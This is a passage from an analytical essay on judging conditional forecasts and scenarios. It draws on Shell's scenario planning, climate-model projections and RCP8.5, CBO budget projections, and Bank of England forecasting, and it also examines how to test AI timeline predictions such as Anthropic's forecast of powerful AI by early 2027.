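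The policies would be harder to score than the forecasts. If a government pays for a precaution against an AI catastrophe and no catastrophe happens, the precaution may have been a waste of money or a sensible response to a real danger. Researchers can't tell which from a single outcome. They can simulate the same decision hundreds of times, but they first have to decide whether the goal is the best average result or the least damage in the worst case.

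## Studies of organisations that plan with scenarios

Experiments show how people react to a scenario over a day or so, but organisations that adopt the method use it for years, with their own money at stake. Advocates usually cite the oil company Shell, which supposedly foresaw the oil crisis of 1973.

### What Shell's planners did

In 1965 Shell introduced a computerised system for planning six years ahead, on the assumption that the oil business would keep growing as before. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013) reports that Shell put a manager called Ted Newland in a cubicle the same year and told him to think about the future.

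The fullest inside account is *Scenarios* (Wack, 1985), by Pierre Wack, who ran Shell's scenario work from 1971. He recalls that the first four scenarios combined obvious uncertainties, such as higher taxes on oil and slower economic growth, and looked sensible, but managers could do nothing with them. So the planners studied what each oil-producing country wanted. Saudi Arabia had huge reserves but couldn't usefully spend the income from pumping much more oil, while Indonesia needed the money but lacked the reserves. No producer had both the ability and a reason to keep raising output as fast as Shell's forecasts required.

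In September 1972 the team presented six new scenarios. Three began with a disruption of supply around 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. The other three described what would have to happen for oil to stay plentiful. One of these required three "miracles" at once: enormous discoveries in every oil region, producers willing to deplete their reserves for money they couldn't spend, and no war or accident that required spare capacity. Shell's official forecast had depended on these conditions, and the scenario made managers examine them.

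By 1973 the planners were sure that oil prices would rise steeply during the 1970s, though not when or by how much. They called the futures in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late "phantom" scenarios. This was closer to a forecast than to a set of scenarios, because they no longer treated the disruption as one possibility among several. If Shell did benefit, much of the benefit came from analysing the producers' interests, which could have supported an ordinary forecast just as well.

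### What the company gained

The embargo began in October 1973, and oil prices quadrupled. In an anniversary booklet, Shell (2013) claims that its decision makers were "mentally prepared for the worst because they had already imagined it". Wack gives a more modest account, in which no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on the scenarios in the months after the 1972 presentation. He credits the 1973 version with preparing Shell for a deep recession and helping it to decentralise, so that its national companies could adjust faster, but he does not estimate the resulting profit.

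Jefferson, Shell's chief economist from January 1974, gives a less favourable account of the company's scenarios in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). He recalls that the crisis hit growth and inflation harder than Shell's operating companies had expected. The highest oil price in the January 1973 scenarios was $6.15 a barrel. Before joining Shell, he says, he told one of its chairmen to expect $10 to $12, which proved about right. If he remembers correctly, his estimate was closer to the actual price than any of the scenarios.

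Scenario work also helped lead Shell into an expensive mistake. The early studies described a larger role for nuclear power, and in 1973 Shell bought half of a company that was developing a new type of reactor. It sold the stake back in 1981, after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably. Newer scenarios helped Shell in 1975, when its chemicals business was considering a major expansion. Jefferson used them to help convince the planners that customers were only refilling their stocks. A fair estimate of what Shell gained from scenarios must include both decisions.

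Historians disagree about how much Shell's scenarios mattered. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, calls the link between scenarios and better strategy or financial success "questionable" and argues that business publishers created the legend around them. General Electric, another early user of scenarios, saw its market share fall steeply in the 1980s. Turnbull (2022), in *'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis'*, replies that Wack's papers show the scenarios did influence Shell, whose leaders decided to warn the governments of oil-importing countries. Both historians could be right, since a scenario can change what executives do without making their company richer.

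Other oil companies also saw trouble ahead. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021) mentions a BP study that predicted OPEC, the producers' cartel, would restrict supply, and Turnbull notes that other oil companies warned governments too. If rivals reached the same conclusion without Wack's team, Shell's foresight is weak evidence for Wack's method.

### One success among many attempts

Even if the scenarios did make Shell a fortune, people would still be telling the story because it turned out well. If 50 large companies write scenarios, and each has a 5% chance of describing, by luck alone, a major shock shortly before it happens, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or 92%. Case studies would then cover the companies that succeeded and leave out the rest.

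Wilkinson and Kupers, a former Shell scenario planner and a former Shell executive, count 34 rounds of global scenarios and updates at Shell since 1971. One scenario from 1977, "Carter Miracle", in which President Jimmy Carter's moral leadership restored confidence, did not come true. If scenarios aren't predictions, Shell's planners shouldn't be faulted for that, or credited with the 1973 scenarios merely because they came true. A better test is whether the scenarios helped managers make better decisions over all the rounds. Wilkinson and Kupers report that top management largely ignored the scenarios in the 1980s, and that the company came close to ending the practice at least three times.

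### Comparing many firms

Surveying many companies avoids relying on one famous example. Wilkinson and Kupers cite a survey of 77 large companies by René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz, which found that formal foresight work helped companies notice change, respond to it, influence others and learn. However, a company can get better at noticing change and still invest badly.

Comparing profits instead would create a different problem, because well-run firms may be more likely to plan with scenarios. Suppose 40% of firms are well run and earn a profit margin of 12%, the rest earn 6%, and using scenarios doesn't change either group's margin. If 70% of the well-run firms and 20% of the others use scenarios, users earn 10.2% on average and non-users earn 7.2%, a three-point gap that could be mistaken for a benefit of using scenarios.

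The bias can also run the other way. *Scenario Planning as Organizational Intervention* (Balarezo and Nielsen, 2017) describes a study of 166 firms in which scenario use was more common where business conditions were less predictable, and another in which American firms took up scenarios after external shocks. Firms in trouble may therefore be more likely to plan, which would make a helpful method look useless, much as the emergency safety rules in section 6 looked harmful. Measuring planning several years before profits rules out the explanation that high profits paid for the planning, but not the explanation that good managers caused both.

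### More intuitive, but not necessarily better

Following the same people before and after a scenario exercise removes some of these differences between firms. Bodin, Chermack and Coons (2016), in *The Effects of Scenario Planning on Participant Decision-Making Style*, followed 170 people from ten organisations, although the subtitle mentions four companies. The participants rated 25 statements about how they make decisions, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), before and after the workshops. A comparison group of 44 people answered twice without attending the workshops.

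| Decision style | Participants before | Participants after | Comparison group before | Comparison group after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3.78 | 2.71 | 2.97 | 2.96 |
| Intuitive | 2.91 | 4.02 | 2.68 | 2.66 |
| Dependent on others' advice | 2.85 | 3.57 | 2.89 | 2.96 |
| Avoidant | 2.36 | 1.67 | 2.31 | 2.77 |
| Spontaneous | 2.54 | 1.85 | 3.01 | 2.94 |

Bodin and colleagues had predicted all five changes and regard them as welcome, but the statements used for scoring give reason to doubt that they are. One of the "rational" statements is about double-checking sources to be sure of the facts, and one of the "intuitive" ones puts feeling right about a decision ahead of having a rational reason for it. Many boards would worry if their finance director moved a full point in that direction. Intuition works well for people who have faced similar situations many times, such as experienced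 firefighters, but scenarios are mostly for situations that none of the participants has faced before.

The changes are also suspiciously large for a questionnaire that is supposed to measure habits. After a few workshops, two of the scores had moved by more than a quarter of the scale. The researchers ran the workshops themselves, using a method that Chermack had developed, so participants may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. Bodin and colleagues acknowledge this risk. The comparison group doesn't remove it, because its members attended no workshop and so didn't have the same reason to adjust their answers. They were also volunteers rather than a random sample, and they began with a much lower rational score than the workshop participants.

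The study could easily have included a better measure. In the last workshop, participants rated the risk and return of their organisation's main decisions under each scenario. If they had also rated those decisions before reading any scenarios, the researchers could have seen which choices changed and later checked how those choices turned out.

### What the reviews conclude

Balarezo and Nielsen reviewed 137 articles on scenario planning and judged that there was not enough evidence that it benefits individuals and organisations. Much of the evidence came from practitioners describing their own projects. There were too few large studies for a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies statistically. Researchers also use the term "scenario planning" both for writing stories about the future and for the whole process up to carrying out a strategy, so two studies may be testing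 different things.

Leading advocates are more confident. In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, the introduction to a special issue of the *California Management Review*, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) refer to the method's "proven advantages" and cite two works. One is a 1993 paper by Paul Schoemaker, a co-author of the introduction, whose experiments had no comparison group. The other is a 2023 review of earlier reviews by Kathya Cordova-Pozo and Etiënne Rouwette, which can't be stronger than the original studies. "Proven" is too strong for that evidence. Chermack and colleagues also note that the field has no standard, objective way to judge the quality of a scenario.

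None of the four articles in the special issue compares organisations that used scenarios with similar ones that didn't. The most informative, by Belinda Wade and co-authors, examines public reports from 24 large Australian companies on their use of climate scenarios. Many of the companies treated the exercise as a formality, and only some showed a definite change in their investments, business models or risk management. The true number could be higher, because companies may keep sensitive decisions out of public reports, but they also have good reason to tell investors about changes that sound prudent.

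### Scenarios in government

Another article in the issue describes scenario planning at NASA's Johnson Space Center, which runs much of America's human spaceflight. In 2005 a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy, and a team from outside the leadership wrote three scenarios. In one, the centre linked NASA with private companies and foreign partners. At a retreat in 2006 the centre's leaders rejected the scenarios and wrote their own, still built around destinations in space. But in later years the centre formed alliances with industry and appointed a chief technologist. The article, co-written by a NASA insider of more than thirty years, attributes these changes to the scenarios. Private spaceflight grew quickly over the same period, so NASA would have had good reason to work with companies even without the scenarios.

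Wack's team at Shell warned governments, and concluded from the discussions that they would react only after a crisis had begun. Turnbull, working from British archives, finds that Shell had more influence than this suggests, because people who had worked for oil companies brought scenarios and Shell's ideas about saving energy into Edward Heath's government. Shell had its own reasons for promoting those ideas, since it hoped to discourage governments from nationalising oil or interfering in its business. Evaluators of government scenario work therefore need to ask whether it made decisions better for the public, as well as whether it changed them. The same applies to AI scenarios written by people who want governments to adopt a particular plan.

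Britain's health department adapted three of the government's AI scenarios, which shows that officials used them but not that they changed any decisions. To show that, somebody would need to compare what the department chose with what it had preferred beforehand.

### A study that could settle the matter

In a convincing trial, researchers would recruit several hundred teams facing similar decisions, such as hospitals choosing how much to invest in AI. They would randomly assign each team either to plan with scenarios or to spend the same time on forecasts with specific dates. Each team would record its intended decision before starting and its final decision afterwards. Several years later, assessors who didn't know which method a team had used would measure the results, including money spent on unnecessary precautions.

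Several hundred teams might still be too few to detect an effect on profits. Suppose profit margins vary between firms with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and using scenarios adds 1 point. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, each group needs about 16 × (8/1)² firms, or roughly 1,000. Adjusting for each firm's earlier profits would reduce the number. Detecting a 4-point effect would take only about 64 firms per group, but few workshops can raise margins that much. Small studies of performance will therefore usually miss a realistic benefit, and those that do find one will tend to overestimate it.

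The firms in the trial might also all experience the same events. If they all sell oil, they will go through the same calm years or the same embargo, and even a thousand firms would give researchers evidence about only one event. The trial would have to cover many industries and countries, or focus on shocks that hit organisations separately, such as floods or the failure of a supplier.

Organisations could learn something more easily by keeping records. When the embargo began, some of Shell's decision centres had been preparing for a disruption and others hadn't. Comparing their losses over the next few years would have been a fairer test than comparing Shell with its rivals, because the centres all belonged to the same company, although the managers who prepared were probably better to begin with.

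## The record of conditional projections in climate science and economics

Unlike most scenario planners, climate modellers and economic forecasters have records of conditional projections going back decades. Some have used them to work out how much of each error came from the forecasting model and how much from a condition that wasn't met. AI forecasters could do the same, although the method would be less reliable in their field.

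### Scoring climate models twice

Future warming depends on how much greenhouse gas people emit and how strongly the climate responds. Climate modellers study the response, but they have no special ability to predict emissions, which depend on population, technology and politics. They therefore work with scenarios, each describing a possible path for emissions of greenhouse gases and other pollutants. Carbon Brief's *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* explains that they choose a handful that span a wide range of plausible outcomes. They call the warming modelled under each scenario a projection because it applies only if emissions follow that path.

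A climate projection can miss even if its model is right, because emissions may differ from those it assumed. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) therefore scored 17 projections published between 1970 and 2001 in two ways. The first compared the projected rate of warming with the observed rate, from the year of publication to 2017 or the end of the projection. Ten of the 17 projections passed, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two rates included zero.

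They then corrected for radiative forcing, the change that greenhouse gases and other influences make to the Earth's energy balance, in watts per square metre. For each projection, and for the real climate, they calculated

implied response = 3.7 × change in temperature ÷ change in forcing

Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, so the result is roughly the warming to expect by the time carbon dioxide has doubled. A model with the right physics should give about the same figure as the real climate, even if its emissions scenario was wrong. Of the 17, 14 passed this test.

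| | Passed after correction | Failed after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Passed on warming alone | 9 | 1 |
| Failed on warming alone | 5 | 2 |

The five projections that passed only after correction include the most famous one, which James Hansen and co-authors published in 1988. Their paper gave three scenarios, which featured prominently in testimony to Congress, and called the middle one perhaps the most plausible. That scenario overestimated the warming that followed by about 54%. But it also assumed that forcing would grow 27% faster than it did, mainly because Hansen's team expected too much methane and too many halocarbons, a group of industrial chemicals. More than half of the error came from this assumed forcing, which was the projection's condition. The model's response to a given amount of forcing was about 21% too strong (1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21), which is within the margin of error.

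The projection that passed only on warming was J. Murray Mitchell's, from 1970. It had the second-highest skill score of the 17 on warming alone and the second-lowest after correction. Mitchell's model was too sensitive, but it left out some of the forcing by counting only carbon dioxide, and the two errors cancelled. A comparison with observed temperatures alone would therefore have made it look more reliable than most of the others.

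The improvement from 10 to 14 makes the models look somewhat better than they are. Their average skill score was 0.69 on both tests, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming no change. Scientists also don't know exactly how much forcing occurred, which makes the corrected test easier to pass.

Hausfather and colleagues compared ratios of warming to forcing instead of rerunning the old models. This method assumes that warming rises in proportion to forcing, and that assumption fails when a scenario's forcing barely changes. Hansen's lowest scenario, in which forcing was roughly constant after 2000, failed the corrected test, although the same model passed it with the other two scenarios. Rerunning the original model with the actual forcing would have avoided this problem.

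### Whether scenarios need probabilities

Scoring a model years later doesn't help a planner who has to decide now which scenario to prepare for. In 2000 the IPCC published 40 emissions scenarios without saying how likely any of them was, and its next assessment projected warming of between 1.4 and 5.8°C by 2100. An engineer building a sea wall needs to know how likely the top of that range is. The climatologist Stephen Schneider argued in *Nature* in 2001 that if experts didn't estimate these probabilities, people who know less would guess them.

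Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had worked on the scenarios, replied that probabilities in the natural sciences rest on repeated experiments and measured frequencies. The twenty-first century can't be repeated, and emissions depend on choices people haven't made yet. They feared that expert opinion presented as probabilities would hide how little anyone knew.

The argument about repetition is the weaker part of this reply. Forecasters often give probabilities for single elections and wars, and researchers can score those forecasts across many questions. The argument about choice is harder to answer, because when a government asks how likely high emissions are, it is partly asking about its own behaviour. But experts could estimate the probability of each emissions path if current policies continue. That would give the engineer most of what they need without anyone having to predict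 future treaties.

### How RCP8.5 became "business as usual"

Schneider's warning came true with the next generation of scenarios, the four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). Each is named for its forcing in 2100, so RCP8.5 reaches 8.5 watts per square metre, the highest of the four. It was also the only one without climate policy, so many readers took it to show what would happen if governments did nothing. According to the Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021), its developers intended it as a high-emissions scenario, but scientists and the press widely described it as business as usual.

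In a 2020 comment in *Nature*, Zeke Hausfather and Glen Peters argued that it was misleading to label RCP8.5 "business as usual". The scenario required an enormous expansion of coal use, while policies already in place were expected to lead to about 3°C of warming by the end of the century. Studies that calculated damage under RCP8.5 were therefore estimating the damage in an unlikely future, even if readers took the results as a forecast of what would happen by default.

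*RCP8.5 tracks cumulative CO2 emissions* (2020) defended the pathway, finding that it agreed with total historical emissions to within 1% and was the best match to current and stated policies up to the middle of the century. The paper also described the pathway's emissions in 2100 as still highly plausible. The match to past totals is weak evidence for the claim about 2100. Two paths that each emit 40 billion tonnes a year for fifteen years have the same total over that period, even if emissions then triple on one and fall to zero on the other. The claim about mid-century is more useful because it gives someone planning a road or a dam for the next 30 years a reason to keep using RCP8.5.

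Other scientists worried about how people would use the correction. Mann (2020), in *The STORY about the 'business as usual' story is misleading*, pointed out that a *Wall Street Journal* article dismissing the need for rapid emissions cuts had relied on an earlier piece by Hausfather. Gavin Schmidt (2020), in *BAU wow wow*, was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but didn't think this would change much of substance. He seems to underestimate how much the label mattered, since it was the only indication non-specialist readers had of how likely the scenario was.

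Van Vuuren et al. (2026) describe the revised scenarios that climate modellers will use for the next IPCC assessment. The WCRP's *cmip7 scenarios explainer* notes that the highest scenario is lower than before and that the lowest no longer keeps warming under 1.5°C. According to MatthewDahlhausen (2026), in *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7*, the new set has no baseline. The scenarios assume less climate policy than today, the same or more, and the one with current policy leads to about 2.9°C of warming. Readers who want a default future can now use the current-policy scenario, whose description states its condition.

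Hausfather, Peters and Forster report in *On the death of RCP8.5* that Van Vuuren's group considers the old high-emissions path to have become "implausible", partly because of trends in the cost of renewable energy. The scientists had withdrawn the assumption about emissions, without finding that such emissions would cause less warming than the models calculated. President Trump nonetheless posted that the UN's climate committee had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Lowering the top emissions scenario also doesn't rule out the temperatures that people associate with RCP8.5, since the WCRP says warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 if the climate proves more sensitive than expected.

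It's less clear whether people should have considered RCP8.5 implausible from the start. Climate policy and cheap solar panels have made heavy coal use less likely than it was in 2011, so the scenario may have been a fair warning at the time even though it is a poor one now. If the IPCC had published even rough probabilities in each assessment, we would have a record to check.

### Budgets under current law

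CBO, which by statute doesn't forecast changes in the law, has an official procedure for evaluating projections whose conditions failed. After a fiscal year ends, it adds to its projection the estimated effects of any laws Congress passed in the meantime, then compares the result with the actual budget. It uses estimates made around the time each law passed, so errors in those estimates still count as projection errors.

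When CBO assesses its projections, it normally corrects for legislation but not for unexpected decisions by the president, because their effects can be hard to separate from everything else. It based its January 2025 projection on the tariffs in force on January 17. The new administration then raised them, and customs duties brought in $195 billion instead of the projected $76 billion (CBO 2026). This time CBO also published figures without customs duties.

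| Error in the projected 2025 deficit | June 2024 projection | January 2025 projection |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted for new laws | $214 billion too high | $101 billion too high |
| Also leaving out customs duties | $95 billion too high | $13 billion too low |

Apart from the tariffs, CBO's January projection was almost exactly right, but partly by luck, because CBO underestimated both spending and other revenue and the errors offset each other. Leaving out customs duties is also a crude way to correct for the tariffs, because tariffs affect the income taxes that companies and workers pay.

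Over a longer period, many of the errors did not come from new laws. In a 2019 evaluation of projections going back to 1984, CBO found that after adjusting for legislation, its deficit projections were off by an average of 1% of GDP for the next fiscal year and 2% for the sixth year of the projection, counting overestimates and underestimates alike. The errors were larger when a recession was starting. CBO underestimated the 2023 deficit by an unusually large 3.9% of GDP, even after adjusting for legislation, because spending was far higher than it expected and revenue far lower.

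Brady (2019), in *CBO's Report on Errors in Its Projections*, concludes that Congress is the largest source of error in CBO's deficit projections "by orders of magnitude". Later laws added an average of 0.8% of GDP to the deficit in the next fiscal year and 1.6% in the sixth, which Brady compares with CBO's average errors of 0.2% and 0.1%. But overestimates and underestimates cancel out in CBO's averages. Without that cancelling, CBO's errors were 1% and 2%, about as large as the average effect of new laws. The figures do support the narrower conclusion that Congress pushes deficits in one direction, while CBO's other errors go in both directions.

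Brady wants an additional baseline that assumes Congress will keep doing what it usually does, such as extending tax cuts that are about to expire, which would be a better prediction. The current-law baseline is still useful because CBO measures the cost of a proposed law against it. If it already included the tax cut that Congress was debating, the tax cut would appear to cost nothing. The Mercatus Center's *Improving CBO Projections* therefore undervalues current-law projections when it objects that they are mere accounting exercises and give Congress no information about alternative policies.

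### Interest rates and the Bank of England

A central bank's inflation forecast depends on an interest rate that the bank itself sets. The Bank of England has traditionally forecast inflation on the assumption that interest rates will follow the path that financial markets expect. Suppose markets expect the Bank to hold its rate at 5%, and on that assumption the Bank forecasts inflation of 1% in two years, below its 2% target. A careful reader will infer that the Bank intends to cut rates by more than markets expect, which should bring inflation closer to 2%, so the 1% figure isn't a prediction of what will happen. Markets will then change their expectations, and publishing the forecast can therefore make it "immediately out of date", as The Herald put it.

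After inflation reached double figures in 2022, the Bank of England asked Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, found that the Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but that those of other central banks and UK forecasters had worsened about as much. None of them had foreseen the pandemic, the supply shortages or the rise in energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine.

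Bernanke recommended that the Bank regularly prepare alternative scenarios and publish selected ones next to its central forecast. He also advised it to put less emphasis on the forecast that uses the market's interest-rate path, and to warn readers very clearly when its policymakers don't believe the assumptions. He wanted the Bank to use scenarios to work out how much assumptions, human judgement and other causes each contributed to past errors. The Bank of England (2024) accepted all 12 of his recommendations and acknowledged that its assumptions aren't always what its policymakers think most likely.

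The Bank of England has since done much of this. Its *Monetary Policy Report* (February 2026) presented the central projection as a reasonable baseline if neither persistent inflation nor weak demand became a serious problem, and included scenarios for other outcomes. In April, with the war in Iran making energy prices very uncertain, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. By July, the Bank was again publishing a central projection, alongside scenarios.

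Alan Taylor, a member of the committee that sets interest rates, thinks the central forecast should stay. In *Central reservations*, Taylor (2026) points out that none of the April scenarios was the committee's best guess, and that scenarios can't replace a view of what is most likely. Readers of the April report could easily have treated its mildest scenario as the missing central forecast, a risk that climate scientists would recognise. In that scenario, according to Reuters (2026), energy prices followed the path implied by futures markets, which is also what the Bank's usual forecast assumes.

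The Bank has also done the kind of test that Hausfather and colleagues only approximated. Its staff reran the models behind the August 2021 forecast with the energy prices, interest rates, exchange rates and government budgets that actually followed. Taylor reports that changes in energy prices and other global factors explain much of the error at the peak of inflation in late 2022. However, part of that explanation is an "additional impact" of world export prices, which staff estimated from what had happened to inflation. This part shouldn't count in the old models' favour, because they didn't include it.

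Correcting the inputs can also go wrong when forecasters have already compensated for a condition they doubt. Taylor argues that the market's interest-rate path has recently been too high to be a good prediction. Inflation should have fallen below target on that path, but the published forecasts showed it returning to about 2%, which implied extra demand that never appeared. If someone reran such a forecast with the lower rates that occurred but kept the extra demand, it would overshoot. The error would be wrongly attributed to the model, when it came from an adjustment that made sense only with the original rates.

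### Scoring an AI timeline

The same two tests can be applied to an AI forecast that includes compute as an input. In the compute model of Whitfill and colleagues, each doubling of research compute multiplies the time horizon by about 1.85. A forecaster who starts from a time horizon of 10 hours and assumes that compute will grow fourfold a year would expect four doublings in two years, and so a time horizon of 10 × 1.85⁴, or about 117 hours. If investment slows and compute only doubles each year, rerunning the model with two doublings gives 10 × 1.85², or about 34 hours. The forecaster's conclusion should then depend on the time horizon that testers measure.

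| Measured time horizon | Original forecast, 117 hours | Rerun, 34 hours | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 hours | More than three times too long | Nearly right | The model was sound, but the assumption about compute failed |
| 110 hours | Nearly right | Less than a third of the true figure | Something other than compute drove progress, and two errors cancelled |
| 12 hours | Almost ten times too long | Nearly three times too long | Both the assumption and the model were wrong |

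The middle row corresponds to Mitchell's projection. People would praise the forecaster for a model that was badly wrong about what causes progress, and the model's next forecast could be far off.

Forecasters could rerun a model with corrected inputs only if they had saved the exact version and any adjustments they made by hand. They should also state in advance which inputs they will correct. Otherwise they could keep replacing assumptions until the rerun matched the outcome, and blame every error on the inputs rather than the model.

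Most timeline models have no input for a government-ordered pause, so nobody can rerun them with one. For events like this, CBO's treatment of new laws suggests a solution. When a company or government slows development, forecasters could immediately publish an estimate of the delay, as the AI Futures Project did for Anthropic's late training run, and later add it to the old forecast. Because they would publish the estimate before knowing the outcome, they couldn't choose it to make the forecast look accurate.

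Climate science is an imperfect comparison for AI forecasting. Carbon dioxide absorbed heat in the same way in 2017 as in 1970, so a climate model that passes the corrected test has probably captured something that will still be true in 2050. The relationship between compute and time horizon is a pattern from a few years of data, with no physical law behind it, and it may already be changing as AI takes over more of the research. A model based on it could pass in 2027 and fail in 2029 because the process had changed. Economists have the same difficulty, which is one reason Bernanke wanted the Bank to keep re-estimating its models.

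AI companies also keep much of the necessary data secret. If outsiders knew only that compute had grown by a factor of between 1.5 and 3 a year, the rerun in the example would give anything from 21 to 70 hours. A model with a large error could then pass the test, much as uncertainty about forcing made the climate test easier to pass.

The most serious problem with correcting AI forecasts for actual compute is that compute depends on AI progress. Over the few decades that Hausfather and colleagues studied, warming had little effect on emissions. But suppose a forecaster overestimates how useful AI will be, and disappointed investors cut their spending on compute. Rerunning the forecast with the lower spending would attribute the error to the investors, although they cut spending because AI was less useful than the forecaster predicted. Forecasters who predict compute as part of the model,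 instead of assuming it, should therefore also publish the uncorrected score.

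## How to read a published AI forecast

The AI Futures Project has put its timeline model online, so anyone can rerun it with their own inputs. Many other forecasts come without a model, but readers can still check them roughly by doing some arithmetic with what the forecaster published.

1. Find out what the forecaster predicts and by when. Check whether the date is a median, a most likely year or the earliest date they consider plausible.
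2. List the stated conditions, including any in captions, footnotes and appendices.
3. List the unstated ones. The usual candidates are funding, new laws, war, voluntary restraint by AI companies, and the supply of chips and electricity.
4. Ask whether the figure is a model's output or the forecaster's final view.
5. Estimate how likely each condition is to hold, and what you would expect if it failed.
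6. Combine the branches into one probability, using the formula in section 1.
7. Decide which version of the forecast your decision needs.

The fifth step takes the most judgement. Conditions often fail together, so it is usually safer to estimate the chance that anything delays AI by six months than to multiply five separate guesses. If the forecast date is less than two years away, a deliberate slowdown is often the only disruption worth much thought.

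The last step is to choose which probability to use, which depends on who is deciding. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance of some milestone by the end of 2028 if no government slows development, and a 20% chance if one does. With a 25% chance of a slowdown, the unconditional probability is 50%. A company planning how much computing capacity to rent for 2029 should use the 50%, because it will have to accept whatever governments do.

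A legislator voting on the slowdown needs the 60% and the 20%, not the 50%, which already includes a guess about how the vote will go. The legislator should also check that the 20% describes a slowdown the legislature chooses to impose. If the forecaster was imagining one that followed a frightening accident, the 20% partly reflects the accident, the same problem as with the emergency safety rules in section 6.

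### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic advised the White House on its plans for AI. In the summary on its website, Anthropic wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". It defined powerful AI as systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can use a computer in every way a remote worker does. They could also work on their own for hours, days or weeks, and control laboratory equipment and robots through digital connections.

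That gives a milestone and a date, but the company's confidence is harder to determine. Anthropic (2025) worded the date less firmly in the submission itself, and Fortune (2025) reported a looser forecast from Amodei a month later.

| Where | Wording | Natural reading |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, October 2024 | Could come as early as 2026, but could take much longer | Possible by 2026 |
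| Submission, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | Earliest plausible date |
| Same submission | "will be built during this Administration" | Almost certain by January 2029 |
| Website summary | "we expect" it in late 2026 or early 2027 | More likely than not by early 2027 |
| Amodei, as Fortune reported in April 2025 | AI better than humans at almost everything in two to three years | 2027 or 2028 |

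The website cites Amodei's essay for its prediction, although he is much more cautious in the essay. A reader who saw only the website would get the most confident version of the predicted date.

The website states no conditions. In the submission, the date is "based on current research trajectories", which is better read as a reason for the date than as a condition. If it were a condition, any company that missed the date could say the condition wasn't met because the trajectory had changed.

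A more useful condition appears several pages later, in a request for more electricity. Anthropic expected that training a single frontier model would take about five gigawatts by 2027, and warned that without enough power American developers might have to postpone important research. The date therefore depended partly on a policy that Anthropic was asking the White House to adopt. To decide on that policy, officials needed one date with the extra power and another without it, but the submission gives only one.

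Anthropic didn't mention a funding collapse, a war over Taiwan, a law against large training runs or its own decision to slow down. It also gave no probability or model, so the date is best read as the company's general view.

In Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, an analyst at the AI safety group made the prediction testable in late 2025. The analyst inferred that powerful AI would be able to do three things:

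- virtually all AI research and development, without human help;
- virtually all the remote scientific work of a typical company or laboratory in most relevant fields;
- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely.

If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, the prediction is false. The analyst assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%, and gave 6% as their own estimate.

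Unstated conditions can't explain the gap between 50% and 6%, so Anthropic and the analyst disagreed about the technology. July 2027 was about 28 months away when Anthropic made the forecast. With section 1's illustrative 5% annual hazard of a permanent stop, the chance of reaching that date without one is e^(−0.05 × 2.33), or 89%, which lowers 50% only to about 45%. Disruption alone would lower it to 6% only if the chance of something stopping AI before July 2027 were 88%.

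### Checking the forecast before its date

If Anthropic was right, waiting until July 2027 to find out would leave no time to prepare, so the analyst worked backwards from powerful AI in March 2027 to what should happen before then. The analyst started with the sequence of events in *AI 2027* and shortened it to about 60% of its length, because AI was already about four months behind that scenario.

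| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most engineering tasks that take a person a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not given here | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | Not given here | Virtually all AI research and development |

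The analyst's own forecast for the end of 2026 was a speed-up of about 1.75 times, with AI typically managing tasks of nearly a day.

By summer, progress was between the two paths. In August the AI Futures Project published Kokotajlo's estimate that AI was making programmers about twice as fast. That was already more than the analyst expected by December, but less than Anthropic's path required by June. In an internal survey in April, Anthropic's employees had given estimates averaging four times, but the forecasters thought the employees were probably overestimating.

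The autumn evidence is more favourable to Anthropic. Lifland and colleagues estimated from METR's report that AI was making Anthropic's overall progress about 1.7 times as fast. The Redwood analyst had guessed that making engineers ten times as fast might make progress only about 1.7 times as fast. Together, the two estimates imply that engineers were working at roughly ten times their normal speed, well above the five times required by September. This inference is rough, because AI may also be helping researchers choose better experiments, and METR's range included a much smaller effect.

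So the forecast is still unresolved in early December 2026, and 6% now looks too low. In the AI Futures Project's model runs that matched METR's estimate, the median date for a superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. But the analyst considers powerful AI more capable than that, so by July AI might be able to do all of Anthropic's research and still be unable to do most office jobs. The prediction would then be neither clearly false nor fully correct. Outsiders might also have to wait to find out, because Anthropic predicted that someone would build powerful AI but did not promise to release it.

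Amodei had also predicted that AI would write 90% of code by about September 2025. The Redwood analyst thought this probably hadn't come true, and that it would have been a poor test of the main forecast anyway. Anthropic's employees reported that AI made them only 20–40% faster, even though it was probably writing most of their code at the time. A good early test measures something that would have to change for the main forecast to come true.

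### How 2027 became 2034

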